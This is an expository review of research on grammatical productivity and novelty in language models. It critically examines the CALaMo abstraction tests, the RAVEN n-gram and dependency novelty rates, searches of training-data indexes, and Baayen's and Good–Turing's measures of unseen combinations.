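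So the shifts may show only that the network came to match its corpus more closely. Pannitto's thesis supports this reading, since the rank correlation between the network's patterns and those of the corpus rose from about 0.90 to 0.96 over the same seven checkpoints. A network that knew a few stock phrases with "a" at epoch 5, and had stored many more by epoch 35, would produce the falling series for "a minute" even if it had no category of nouns. A program that only repeated training sentences would score about 0.28 for that pair, and so would rank as more productive than the trained network under this test. All five falling pairs ended above the corpus value, so by the test's own logic, the network's abstract patterns still depended more on the concrete phrases than they do in the speech it learned from.

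Pannitto and Herbelot had also predicted that the largest shifts would occur when two patterns' contexts in the corpus were moderately similar. If the contexts are almost the same, a learner needs only the concrete pattern. "By and large", for example, hardly requires a general pattern of preposition, conjunction and adjective. If the contexts are very different, the two patterns may be unrelated. To test the prediction, they sorted patterns into three groups by average shift and found that the groups differed significantly in their similarity in the corpus (p < 10⁻²⁷).

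They took this as support for their prediction, but a closer fit to the corpus would produce part of the same result. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so a pair with a corpus similarity of 0.95 can fall by at most 0.05 before reaching that value. Pairs with high corpus similarity would therefore show small falls whether or not the network was abstracting. Also, two of the five falling pairs in the table have corpus similarities of only 0.10 and 0.13.

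Pannitto and Herbelot call their method preliminary and say the results need confirmation on particular sets of structures and with other models. Their main caveat is that the parser learned its categories from other kinds of text and imposes them on both the child-directed speech and the babbling. The network received only characters as input. A parser will probably label an invented word after "a" as a noun, so the phrase counts as an instance of "a NOUN" however the network produced it.

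Pannitto and Herbelot (2022) returned to the experiment in a short review, *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Validate Usage-Based Theories of Grammar Acquisition?* They drew the safer conclusion that it confirms that networks tend to reproduce the particular input they receive.

### Abstraction chains and a population of networks

*CALaMo* (Constructionist Assessment of Language Models) turns the test into a general framework. Two patterns form an abstraction chain if one is a more lexicalised instance of the other. For example, "SUBJECT give INDIRECT-OBJECT OBJECT" is an instance of the same pattern with any verb. The distance between two such patterns is 1 minus their cosine similarity. Pannitto and Herbelot expect this distance to stay level or grow from each checkpoint to the next as a learner becomes productive. Of the eight printed pairs, only the pair "a minute" and "a NOUN" meets this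 expectation at every checkpoint.

The framework also treats each network as an individual speaker. Linguists usually compare a model with an average speaker, but children hear different things and end up with different grammars. The ten LSTMs trained on different samples of child-directed speech shared 9,086 of 11,051 patterns, and Pannitto and Herbelot call the shared patterns the core. According to the thesis, a pattern was assigned to a network only if it was among the 10,000 highest-scoring patterns in that network's output. So a pattern outside the core may still occur in the output of all ten networks but score too low in some of them to be counted.

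The kind of input had a much larger effect than the choice of sample. Pannitto combined three of the ten networks with six new ones, three trained on subtitles and three on Simple English Wikipedia. The networks' lists included 13,732 patterns that occurred in every sample, but only 3,277 of these were in the lists of all nine networks.

The most frequent patterns in a sample tended to score highest in the network's output, with a correlation of about 0.75. The exceptions included two partly lexicalised patterns, "a lot of NOUN" and "gonna be …", which were unusually rare for core patterns. This may reflect the score more than learning, since mutual information is high for words that nearly always occur together, even when they are not especially frequent.

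These lists contain almost no evidence of novelty. The lists of the ten similar networks held 11,078 patterns, and only 27 were missing from any network's training sample. Most of the 27 seem to come from badly formed sentences, including strings of "la la la". Even a highly productive speaker would produce few new patterns at this level of description, because a pattern like "a NOUN" occurs in any sample of English. The speaker's novelty would be in the words that fill the slot.

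Pannitto and Herbelot's account of categories also limits what their results can show. A researcher cannot ask a network what it knows about grammar, so the researcher has to describe both the input and the output. In *CALaMo*, grammar is a function that the linguist applies to text, and "DETERMINER NOUN" is part of that function. Finding the pattern in a network's output shows that the linguist can describe the output with it, but the network may have produced the same text another way, such as by using one class of words that often follow "wait a" and another that often follow "pet the".

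### Patterns that a model confirms too easily

The analyst's choice of categories would matter less if models could reject bad ones. In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) tested whether models can do this by trying to get them to confirm constructions that do not exist. They collected 100 English sentences for each of five sentence types, such as the passive and the double-object pattern, and checked that each set contained only one construction.

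In their first experiment, Dunn and Eida gave GPT-4 an invented name such as "the Pristine Exemplar construction", an example sentence and six more sentences, and asked for the three that belonged to the construction. All seven sentences were of the same type, so there was no correct answer, but GPT-4 almost always chose three anyway. Dunn and Eida then measured how consistently it grouped or separated the same two sentences across different names and examples. Consistency was between 90% and 95% for every name and sentence type. A linguist who believed in the Pristine Exemplar construction would have taken this consistency as confirmation.

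These percentages are hard to interpret because Dunn and Eida give no figure for random sorting. Each prompt contains 15 pairs of sentences, and 100 sentences can form 4,950 pairs, so across 100 prompts the average pair appears only 0.3 times. A pair that appears once cannot be sorted inconsistently. If the percentages include such pairs, random sorting would also score above 90%.

In the second experiment, Dunn and Eida used embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes for a piece of text, from Pythia 1.4b, an open model. They first trained a classifier to tell the five real constructions apart, and its F-scores were between 0.79 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Then they had an algorithm split each set of 100 sentences into two groups and trained a classifier to tell those groups apart. The F-scores for these false distinctions were higher, between 0.93 and 0.99. The algorithm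 failed to find two groups only once, for passives with unaltered embeddings. Dunn and Eida inspected sentences from the two groups and found no grammatical difference between them. For example, "You can change the color of a control" was in one group and "You change the layout by moving the fields to predefined drop areas" was in the other.

High scores are unsurprising here because the algorithm forms its two groups by drawing a straight boundary through the embeddings, and the classifier then looks for a straight boundary in the same embeddings. Almost any collection of points would give a good result. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that Pythia has constructions unknown to English speakers, but it does show that a classifier's success cannot establish that a construction exists, which is Dunn and Eida's main methodological point.

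Likewise, a study of any pattern defined in advance can find that a model has or lacks that pattern, but it cannot find one that the analyst never thought of. Dunn and Eida imagine a model that has 9,000 of the 10,000 constructions an English speaker knows, together with 20,000 that no speaker knows. Existing tests would report a success rate of 90%. Catenae reduce this problem because the program extracts every connected pattern, but the parser still supplies the parts of speech and relations.

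### Partly lexicalised patterns in transformers

The similarity test also lacked a comparison with a learner that only stores what it has seen. Jian and Manning built such a learner for their study of GPT-2, a transformer. They looked at the slot after verbs with a preposition, as in "gave … to the ___". For this learner, they counted which words occurred near each verb in the construction, treating more text as equivalent to more training. They then measured how much the verbs differed from one another as the counts grew.

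In the counts, verbs of giving at first became less similar to each other, because each had occurred with only a few words and those words differed from verb to verb. They became more similar only as those words began to overlap, and they did not differ more from verbs of motion than from each other until then. In GPT-2, the two classes were separate as soon as the predictions began to change. Storing words verb by verb therefore does not reproduce the order in which GPT-2 learned. But the counts treat "aunt" and "uncle" as unrelated words, so the comparison does not rule out a learner that stores examples and extends them by analogy.

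This early separation of classes may only appear to conflict with the account in which a network begins with "a minute" and reaches "a NOUN" later. GPT-2's classes were already distinct by step 300 of 400,000, whereas the LSTM's first checkpoint came after five passes through its whole corpus. The LSTM may have gone through a similar phase before that checkpoint.

*Everyone Was Right* (2026) suggests that word-specific and abstract knowledge need not compete. The study split the internal representations of words in six transformer models into a component for the individual word, a component for its class, and an interaction between them. For parts of speech, the word component was 0.66 to 0.85 and the class component was 0.04 to 0.08. For grammatical roles such as subject and object, the figures were 0.83 to 0.90 and 0.05 to 0.10. A transformer's representation of "minute" is thus mostly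 about that word, but it also contains something it shares with other nouns. The size of a component does not show how much the model uses it to predict the next word.

Evidence about use comes from changing the context and observing how the prediction changes. Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, did this with RoBERTa, a 2019 transformer that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. They hid one word at a time and recorded the probability RoBERTa gave it. In "It was so big that it fell over", the construction requires "so". In "I was so happy that I was freed", other words such as "very" would also fit. A cut-off of 0.78 on the probability of "so" correctly sorted 272 of 277 sentences into those that require the word and those that do not.

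Fixed words in most other partly lexicalised constructions also had high probabilities. The exception was "at" in sentences like "He kicked at the ball", where several other words are possible. RoBERTa also usually limited an open slot to the right kind of word. In sentences like "The more, the merrier", Rozner and colleagues hid each of 99 comparative words and looked at the candidates that together made up 98% of the probability. In 95 cases, every candidate was a comparative.

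A high probability does not always indicate a construction. In "Alice went to the hardware store and bought a hammer", "hardware" has a probability of 0.92, probably because of the word "hammer". A low probability does not rule out a construction either, since RoBERTa gives the name "Green Day" a high probability only if a word such as "band" is nearby. Rozner and colleagues conclude that these probabilities are one clue among several for both linguists and learners.

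Rozner and colleagues' test of "day after day" comes closest to a test of productivity, because both nouns are open slots that must hold the same word. They picked 100 nouns from RoBERTa's vocabulary and had GPT-4 write sentences that used each noun in the pattern with "by", "after", "upon" and "to". One researcher rated the sentences, and 162 were acceptable enough to keep. When they hid one of the two nouns, RoBERTa generally gave the right word a high probability with "after" and "upon" and a lower one with "by" and "to". Linguists had already described "after" and "upon" as the more flexible prepositions in this pattern. Rozner and colleagues think it unlikely that RoBERTa's training data contained the sampled nouns in this pattern, but they do not report searching the data to check.

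## How often do models produce combinations that their training data lacks?

A search of RoBERTa's training data would show whether the nouns that Rozner and colleagues sampled were new to the pattern of "day after day". *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method based on such a search, called RAVEN, short for "rating verbal novelty". RAVEN measures a novelty rate, the share of items in a model's output that do not appear in its training data. The largest model it tested was GPT-2, from 2019, so the figures are out of date, but later studies of novelty mostly start from this procedure.

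### How RAVEN measures novelty

For the models that trained on Wikipedia, the procedure has four steps:

1. Take 1,000 passages of 512 words from the test set, which the models did not train on. These passages are the prompts.
2. Have the model continue each prompt for 1,000 words, drawing every word from the 40 with the highest probabilities. This decoding method is called top-40 sampling.
3. Look up each item of the output in the training data and in the context, which is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. An item found in neither place is novel.
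4. Do the same for the words that followed each prompt in the original article.

The last step is to measure the novelty rate of held-out human text as a baseline. People reuse word combinations too, so a model's novelty rate of 3% is hard to interpret without the rate for human writing on the same subject.

Three of the networks (an LSTM, a transformer, and Transformer-XL) were trained on Wikitext-103, a set of Wikipedia articles with 103 million words. Transformer-XL is a transformer that also carries information forward from earlier text, as an LSTM does. GPT-2 was trained on WebText, 7.7 billion words from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The prompts and baseline for GPT-2 also came from WebText.

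The items include n-grams, which are sequences of n words (a bigram has two, a trigram three), and grammatical structures identified by a parser.

### Familiar pairs in unfamiliar sentences

In the human continuations of the Wikipedia prompts, 6% of bigrams were novel, compared with 2% to 3% in the models' continuations. For trigrams, the figures were 31% for people and 17% to 22% for the models. Beyond six words, however, the models' n-grams were novel more often than the human ones. Most n-grams of five or more words were novel for every model.

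The grammatical structures followed a similar pattern. A dependency arc is a pair of words and the relation between them, such as "ferret" as the object of "examined". A dependency role is a single word and its place in a relation, such as "ferret" as the object of any verb.

| Share that is novel | Human, Wikipedia | LSTM | Transformer | Transformer-XL | Human, web | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
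| A sentence's sequence of parts of speech | 75% | 77% | 75% | 74% | 59% | 62% |
| A sentence's phrase structure | 76% | 78% | 75% | 74% | 61% | 64% |
| Dependency arcs | 13% | 7% | 8% | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Dependency roles | 0.50% | 0.15% | 0.24% | 0.21% | 0.15% | 0.07% |

About three quarters of both human-written and model-written sentences had a structure that appears nowhere in the Wikipedia training set. Models produced novel arcs and roles at 30% to 62% of the human rates. The last row comes closest to measuring productivity in the strict sense, because a novel role means that a word fills a slot it never fills in the training data.

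The human rates are lower for web text than for Wikipedia, probably in part because GPT-2's training set is about 75 times larger, so fewer combinations are missing from it. A novelty rate therefore has to be compared with a baseline for the same corpus. The rate expected of a fully productive speaker has to be calculated separately.

A sentence can be new even if all its parts appear in the training data. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with a training set of one sentence, "alligators resemble crocodiles, and dolphins resemble sharks". A model that writes "alligators resemble sharks" has made a new trigram from two bigrams in the training set. A model that writes "crocodiles resemble dolphins" has also made a new trigram, but both of its bigrams are new too. The two outputs get the same score for trigrams and for sentence structure, and only the bigrams and dependency arcs distinguish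 them.

High novelty is therefore easy to achieve for whole sentences. Meister and Cotterell's trigram model, which can only output three-word sequences from its training data, would also write sentences with new structures. The figure of three quarters rules out a model that copies whole sentences or inserts new words into stored sentence templates, but a model that joins stored pairs could match it. Evidence against pair reuse has to come from the novel bigrams, arcs and roles.

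### Nouns with a new determiner

McCoy and colleagues also looked for nouns that a model had used with a determiner they never appear with in the training data. They verified each case by reading every training sentence that contained the noun, and to keep this manageable they considered only nouns that appeared in at most 500 training sentences. The method finds reliable examples but does not measure how often they occur.

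McCoy and colleagues found that every model paired some nouns with "a" or "the" when the training data never did. Transformer-XL wrote "The selfie featuring Jackson" and the transformer wrote "the bouillon", although both nouns occur in the training data with "a" but never with "the". The LSTM wrote "a coarse keratin" and the transformer wrote "a 'very clever' female tilefish", although both nouns occur there with "the" but never with "a". McCoy and colleagues conclude that the models have not simply memorized particular determiner-noun pairs.

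Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. In all three cases where a Wikipedia model used a new "a", at least one adjective stands between the determiner and the noun. A model that joins stored pairs could have combined "a coarse" from one sentence with "coarse keratin" from another, and "a" would still count as a new determiner for "keratin". In "the selfie" and "the bouillon" the two words are adjacent, so joining stored pairs could not produce these phrases unless the training data contain a compound like "the bouillon cubes", where "the" belongs to "cubes". Analogy could still explain every case. For example, "tilefish" occurs in much the same contexts as the names of other fish that take both determiners.

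### Decoding, repeated passages and parser errors

Top-40 sampling lowers the novelty rate regardless of what the model has learned. If "ferret" is the 600th most probable word after "a", the model cannot write "a ferret" at that point, even if it gives the phrase a reasonable probability. Word pairs missing from the training data mostly involve uncommon words, which this method discards.

McCoy and colleagues measured novelty by giving each generated word a score equal to the length of the shortest novel sequence that ends with it. If "rules will not be" is novel but "will not be" appears in the training data, "be" scores 4. They capped the scores at 5 so that a few long copied passages would not dominate the average. A higher average means less novelty. Raising k in top-k sampling, p in nucleus sampling or the temperature made the text more novel but also worse, as measured by its perplexity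 under a different language model. Perplexity is a rough measure of quality because repetitive text also has low perplexity.

GPT-2's output came closest to human text with nucleus sampling that kept the most probable tokens making up 95% of the probability. Its average score was 4.41, compared with 4.47 for people, and its perplexity was 93.7, compared with 89.4. With this setting, GPT-2 was about as novel as the human writers, and its text was only slightly lower in quality. In the journal version, McCoy and colleagues (2023) accordingly limit the claim of low local novelty to text from "a standard sampling scheme". None of the Wikipedia models matched its human baseline with any decoding method.

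Repeated passages distort the rate too. When a model copies one, every word counts as attested, but the copying is weak evidence of how the model builds ordinary sentences. All the models occasionally copied 100 words or more from their training data, and GPT-2 several times copied over 1,000. The copied passages tend to occur many times in the training data. Wikitext-103 has 159 articles about individual years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition between Oxford and Cambridge, and they share many sentences. All three Wikipedia models generated the same 100-word sequence, which occurs 56 times in these articles. One passage that GPT-2 copied occurs 176,424 times in WebText.

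The human baseline has a related weakness. Its 1,000 continuations total a million words, but they come from the Wikipedia test set, which contains only about 245,000. Many of them therefore overlap, and the human rates are based on much less text than they seem to be.

Parser errors affect counts of novel structures more than most other counts, because parsers are likely to get unusual structures wrong. McCoy and colleagues considered seven aspects of grammar but reported rates for only four. When the parser flagged a word as new in some part of speech, the training data usually contained the word in that part of speech, but the parser had mislabelled it there. Every apparently new phrase-building rule that they inspected was a parser error. The third omitted aspect was the list of arguments that each verb takes, which would have required too much reading to check.

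For each model and baseline, 100 dependency arcs flagged as novel were inspected, and the parser had labelled 75 to 90 of them correctly. Arcs with at most 100 relevant training sentences were then checked against those sentences, and 85% to 95% were truly novel. Applying these corrections to the Wikipedia figures lowers the human rate from 13% to about 10% and the models' rates from 7–8% to 5–6%. The human rate is still higher, though this estimate assumes that the arcs with few sentences to check are typical.

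### New words of good and bad quality

Novelty is evidence of productivity only if the new items are well formed, because a program that produced random strings of words would also have a very high novelty rate. Checking that items are well formed usually takes human judgment.

McCoy and colleagues compared the new words in GPT-2's text with those in human text. GPT-2 writes in pieces of words, so it can assemble words that its training data lack, such as "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness". Novel words made up about 0.22% of both GPT-2's text and the human text. Of GPT-2's novel words, 96% were well formed, compared with 99% of the human ones, and 94% fitted the grammar of their sentence, compared with 97%. GPT-2 chose correctly between "-s" and "-es" in 72 of 74 new plurals, all but "1099es" and "SQLes". It also used new words correctly in grammatical patterns. For example, it gave the new plural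 noun "Huamangas" a plural verb despite a long intervening clause full of singular nouns. GPT-2 could have formed its new words by rule or by analogy with similar words.

GPT-2 did worse on meaning. It described a 4 ml tank that holds 10.4 ml, and only 28% of its new acronyms matched the phrases they stood for, compared with 81% in the human text. Judging its text only by whether it makes sense would therefore underrate its grammar. McCoy and colleagues printed a dozen randomly chosen novel bigrams and judged most of them well used, but gave no percentage.

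### Checking that an item is absent

When a child says "teached", researchers often infer that the child applied the regular past-tense ending, because adults say "taught" and they assume the child has never heard "teached". This inference fails for a model that has read billions of words. McCoy and colleagues listed 92 English verbs with irregular past tenses, searched GPT-2's training data, WebText, for the incorrect regular form of each, and found all 92. GPT-2 wrote "builded" and "seeked" under some decoding methods, but it may have copied them.

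Invented words can also appear in training data. The same search covered 1,339 nonsense words made of a consonant, a vowel and another consonant, such as "wug", which comes from a classic experiment on children's plurals. WebText contains all of them, because part of it lists every possible three-letter sequence. It also contains the plurals of 57% of them.

Researchers need to search the training data even when they choose test items carefully. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, changed a word in each of twelve famous lines, such as the openings of novels, to try to create sentences that certain models could not have seen. Two of the altered lines were already in the training data because other people had written them.

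A search can also miss items that are present. Nik Khah counts only exact matches, which misses copies with a curly quotation mark or a different line break, so any count is a minimum. The index for the OLMo-2 models, a family with open training data, leaves out a short final stage of their pretraining. An offline index returns nothing, which looks the same as a count of zero, so each batch of searches begins with the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice* to confirm that the index is working. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that exact matching often fails to find the source of copied code after someone has renamed its variables.

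Tokenization, the splitting of text into words or pieces of words, can also cause false absences. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) studied Pythia, another family of open models, in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*. They point out that Pythia splits text differently from the index they searched, so their search may have missed some phrases that are in the training data.

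### Searching trillions of words

McCoy and colleagues could compare Wikipedia n-grams one by one, but that becomes impractical with hundreds of billions of words, so newer tools build an index first. The most common kind, a suffix array, lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the places where "a ferret" begins are therefore next to each other in the list. A program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, and their positions in the list give the number of occurrences. For a corpus of 334 billion tokens, finding each one takes about 39 halvings.

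Storage is the main expense. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that earlier indexes took up about 2 to 29 times as much space as the text. Their compressed index takes up 44% as much space as the text, and they used it to index 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on one machine. It stores the text as bytes, so differences in tokenization cannot cause a mismatch.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, which compares a response from an OLMo model with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data in about 4.5 seconds. It finds the longest passages that match word for word and shows the documents that contain them. In a story in the style of Tolkien, for instance, it matched "I'm going on an adventure" to hobbit fan fiction. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the model to write the phrase.

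### Pythia and a better human baseline

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, used an index of this kind to repeat the n-gram part of RAVEN on a much larger scale. They had eight Pythia models each write 500 documents of 1,000 tokens, and they searched the models' entire training corpus, the Pile, which contains 334 billion tokens.

The first human baseline was held-out text from the Pile, which turned out to be contaminated. A quarter of the held-out documents shared a sequence of 50 tokens with the training data, and 2.4% were in the training data in full, far more than chance could produce. The usual cause is that the web contains many copies of the same page, and some copies end up in each part of the corpus. The replacement baseline was Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected. None of these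 documents shared a sequence longer than 66 tokens with the Pile.

With the better baseline, both parts of RAVEN's finding on n-grams reversed.

| | McCoy and colleagues, Wikipedia models | Merrill and colleagues, Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 103 million words | 334 billion tokens |
| Prompt | 512 words | none |
| Decoding method | top-40 sampling | random sampling from all tokens |
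| Human baseline | test set from the same articles | text written after the cut-off date |
| Novel bigrams, model / human | 2–3% / 6% | 8% / 5% |
| Long n-grams | model more novel beyond six words | 10-grams: model 93%, human 98% |

Merrill and colleagues suggest that the difference at short lengths may come from the scale of the models and the data. But within the Pythia family, larger models produced less novel text. For each token, they measured the longest sequence ending there that also appears in the training data. The average length rose from 4.2 tokens for the smallest model to 6.2 for the largest.

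Decoding is a more likely explanation. With top-k sampling, nucleus sampling or a low temperature, Pythia's text was less novel than the human text at every length, as RAVEN also found for short n-grams. Random sampling sometimes draws a very improbable token, so some of the 8% of novel bigrams may be mistakes. The researchers did not check quality, and they point out that "n-gram n-gram n-gram n-gram" would count as a novel sequence. The reversal at long lengths probably comes from RAVEN's human baseline, which contains passages of more than 100 words that also occur in the training data. These passages make people look less novel than they are.

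Low temperatures greatly reduced novelty, and at a temperature of 0.5 only 71% of 10-grams were novel. Beam search with eight candidates always produced the same document, which included a 408-token passage from the training data. Much of what Pythia-12B copied under ordinary sampling was boilerplate, such as a software license that appears 45,000 times in the Pile.

### Familiar sequences are not always copies

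Merrill and colleagues also found that Pythia-12B predicted the last token of an n-gram much better when the n-gram appeared in its training data. This could be a sign of memorization, but those n-grams are also sequences that people tend to write, so a good model would find them easier to predict even without memorizing them.

Nik Khah tried to separate the two explanations by comparing models with different training data. The same sentence from a novel may occur a hundred times in OLMo-2's corpus and ten times in Pythia's. If exposure helps, the model family trained on more copies of a sentence should predict it better. Across 747 sentences, each compared only with others from the same book, the rank correlation between exposure and prediction was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters and −0.07 for larger ones, so exposure explained less than 1% of the variation. Most of these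 sentences occur tens of times in the training data. Exposure might have a strong effect on sentences with over a thousand copies, but those are famous lines that are common in both corpora, so this comparison cannot isolate it. The result for whole sentences does not directly apply to word pairs, but it suggests that finding a sequence a few times in the training data is weak evidence that the model retrieved it.

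A high probability is also weak evidence that a model is copying its training data. Wuhrmann and colleagues collected 4,701 six-token sequences, from text on four technical subjects, in which Pythia-6.9B had given every token a probability of at least 0.9. Only 41% of them occurred in the Pile, ranging from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs. An unknown number of the other 59% do occur there but were missed because of the tokenization mismatch. A model may also assign high probabilities because it is repeating itself or the prompt, and about a fifth of all the sequences partly repeated the prompt. RAVEN avoids this problem by counting anything already in the context as a duplicate.

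### Objections to counting new word sequences

Since 2025, several groups have argued that unattested n-grams are a poor measure of novelty, though they usually want to measure originality or creativity rather than grammatical productivity.

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, combine the novelty rate with a quality score. They had OLMo and Pythia models finish stories, write lines of poetry and solve practical problems with everyday objects, and then searched the models' own training data for n-grams of four to six words. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, scored the quality of each answer. If o is the share of unattested n-grams and q is the quality, both between 0 and 1, the combined score is the harmonic mean

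2 × o × q / (o + q),

which is low if either value is low. Random words with o = 1 and q = 0 score 0, and so does a perfect copy.

On the practical problems, 60% of the 5-grams in the human reference answers were unattested in OLMo's data, compared with 52% in OLMo-7B's answers. On poetry, OLMo-7B had a higher rate than people (41% against 36%) but a much lower quality score (0.39 against 0.63), so counting n-grams alone would have made its poems look more original. The quality score covers both grammar and how well an answer follows the instructions, so a low score doesn't mean that the sentences were ungrammatical. Raising the temperature increased the combined score for novelty and quality up to a point, after which the loss of quality outweighed the gain in new n-grams.

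In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in short passages of fiction. Half of the passages came from the *New Yorker*, and OLMo models wrote the rest from summaries of the same stories. An expression counted as creative if the writers judged that it made sense on its own, fitted the passage and was original. They judged the most novel quarter of expressions not creative about 91% of the time. A quarter of the creative expressions were less novel than average, including "Even when you're here, you're not here".

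This result matters less for grammar. "The vet examined a ferret" is not creative, but it is the kind of sentence that a productivity test is meant to detect. The study's other finding is more relevant. The more novel an expression in the OLMo models' text was, the less likely the writers were to say that it fitted the passage, while novelty made no difference in human text. Errors therefore account for some of a model's novelty rate, and for less of the rate in human text. However, the writers objected mostly to sense and style, and the study did not score grammar separately.

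Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, object that an n-gram count treats a paraphrase as new. They used embeddings, which represent meaning, to measure how close each passage generated by SmolLM, a family of small open models, came to its nearest match in the entire training data. They divided this by the typical closeness of held-out human text. The ratio was about 1 when the models continued a human text, so their output was about as close to the training data as human text was. The ratio was higher when the models generated text without a prompt, even for passages of hundreds of tokens.

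This measure gives a model no credit for novelty when it restates a training sentence in different words. But restating the sentence may require putting known words into patterns where the model has never seen them, and someone studying grammatical productivity would want to count those combinations.

### Models with undisclosed training data

None of these searches is possible when a model's training data is undisclosed, so researchers sometimes search public corpora instead. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) substitutes a public corpus for Llama 2's undisclosed data and describes the matches as text from that corpus, not as confirmed training examples.

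A substitute for the training data can make some copied phrases look novel if it lacks text the model saw, and some novel phrases look copied if it contains text the model never saw. The choice of data may even change a study's conclusion. Padmakumar and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B produced more unattested n-grams than the base version, 71% against 41% for 5-grams in poetry. An earlier study that searched a large collection of internet text instead found fewer unattested n-grams after tuning on people's ratings. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the results could differ because they searched the models' actual training data, though they compared only one pair of models.

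## How much probability should unseen combinations receive?

Held-out human text gives one estimate of how much novelty to expect from a model. Linguists who study word formation use another, which needs only a sample of a pattern's uses. They treat productivity as the probability that the next use of the pattern contains something new.

### Baayen's measure

Baayen, in *Corpus linguistics in morphology*, estimates this chance as

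P = V₁ / N,

where N is the number of tokens of a pattern in a sample and V₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once. Baayen designed the measure for affixes such as "-ness", but it can be computed for any construction with a slot. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 tokens of "a NOUN", and 80 nouns occur in them only once. P is 80/1,000, so the next "a NOUN" has about an 8% chance of containing a noun that is new to the sample.

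Good–Turing estimation uses the number of words seen once to estimate the probability that the next word will be one not yet seen. When 1,001 tokens are in random order, the last token's noun is absent from the other 1,000 only if it occurs exactly once in the full set. Every token is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last noun is new is the number of nouns seen once divided by 1,001. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published the method in 1953 after working with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre.

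The algebra gives the same result. If noun i fills the slot with probability pᵢ, the chance that it is missing from N tokens and then fills the next one is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^N. Adding this up over all nouns gives the total probability of something new, called the missing mass. *Forking* (2026), which applies the idea to the words that can follow a given context in training data, states the exact relation:

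Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^N = E[V₁(N + 1)] / (N + 1),

where E is the average over many samples. V₁/N, computed from a sample of N tokens, is therefore slightly too high as a forecast for token N + 1. The extreme case is a pattern seen once, for which V₁/N is always 1. With larger samples this bias hardly matters, and according to *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

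Applied to a training corpus, the formula predicts how often new text from the same source will contain unattested combinations, so it could be used to check a human baseline like the one in RAVEN. However, the prediction means different things for different kinds of item. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the missing mass for arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from other facts, whereas a learner with the right pattern can produce an unseen determiner-noun pair.

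### Why P falls as the sample grows

A noun that fills the slot once in 1,000 times has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 tokens, a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 and almost no chance of being absent from 10,000. As a sample grows, fewer nouns are left to discover, so P falls even though the speaker's grammar has not changed. P is the slope at the end of the curve that plots the number of types against the number of tokens, and this curve flattens as tokens are added.

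Two patterns with different frequencies are therefore at different points on their curves. Gaeta and Ricca's *Productivity in Italian word formation* (2006) showed how much this matters, using 75 million words from the newspaper *La Stampa*. The table gives P per thousand tokens for five suffixes. The last column uses every token in the corpus, and Gaeta and Ricca regard the values in brackets as less reliable.

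| Suffix | 19,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | Whole corpus (number of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -mente (adverbs, like English "-ly") | (19.0) | 10.1 | 6.4 | 2.6 (317,725) |
| -ità (*verità*, "truth") | (13.4) | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.5 (356,852) |
| -aggio (*lavaggio*, "washing") | 1.5 | | | 1.3 (22,019) |
| -tore (*giocatore*, "player") | (9.4) | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 (273,706) |
| -trice (*giocatrice*, "female player") | 10.8 | | | 9.4 (23,780) |

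On the full corpus, -aggio and -ità look equally productive, but at 19,000 tokens each, -ità scores about nine times as high. The feminine -trice looks more than five times as productive as the masculine -tore on the full corpus, but the two are close at equal sample sizes. The bracketed values are less reliable because their suffixes are so common that 19,000 tokens come from less than three months of the newspaper. In such a small corpus, many of the words seen once are ordinary words that appear only once by chance.

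Baayen interprets such pairs differently. In Dutch, the suffix -ster forms words for women who do something, and P is higher for it than for the more common -er. Baayen takes this to mean that -ster can still form more new words than -er can, because speakers have not yet attached it to most of the verbs it could go with. When Baayen asked people to list as many words as they could in five minutes, they produced many more new words with -ster than with -er. Gaeta and Ricca accept the experiment but argue that it measures what share of a suffix's possible words is still unused. To measure how likely speakers are to apply the suffix to a new verb, they compare P at equal token counts.

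Applying P to a language model would require the same precaution. A million generated words will usually have a higher P than a training corpus of 100 million words, even if the model writes exactly like that corpus, so the fair comparison is with a million words of human text.

### Rare words are not always new words

Good–Turing estimation assumes that every word has a constant probability and that each token is drawn independently. Neither is true of ordinary text. In *On hapax legomena and morphological productivity*, Pierrehumbert and Granell (2018) studied 133 affixes (prefixes, suffixes and similar word parts) in 1.24 billion words of Wikipedia. They drew samples of about 3 million words, counted the words seen only once ("hapax legomena") for each affix, and used the counts to predict how many very rare words with that affix the full corpus contained. These counts explained more than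 80% of the variation between affixes, while counts based on common words, which occur more than 600 times in the full corpus, explained 40% or less.

Words seen once predict the rare end of the vocabulary, but Pierrehumbert and Granell doubt the usual explanation, that writers make these words up. Many of the words were technical terms, such as "interaural" in hearing research, that recur within a few specialised articles. Place names ending in "-ville" were 17 times as numerous as those ending in "-shire", but Wikipedia's editors were using existing names rather than making them up.

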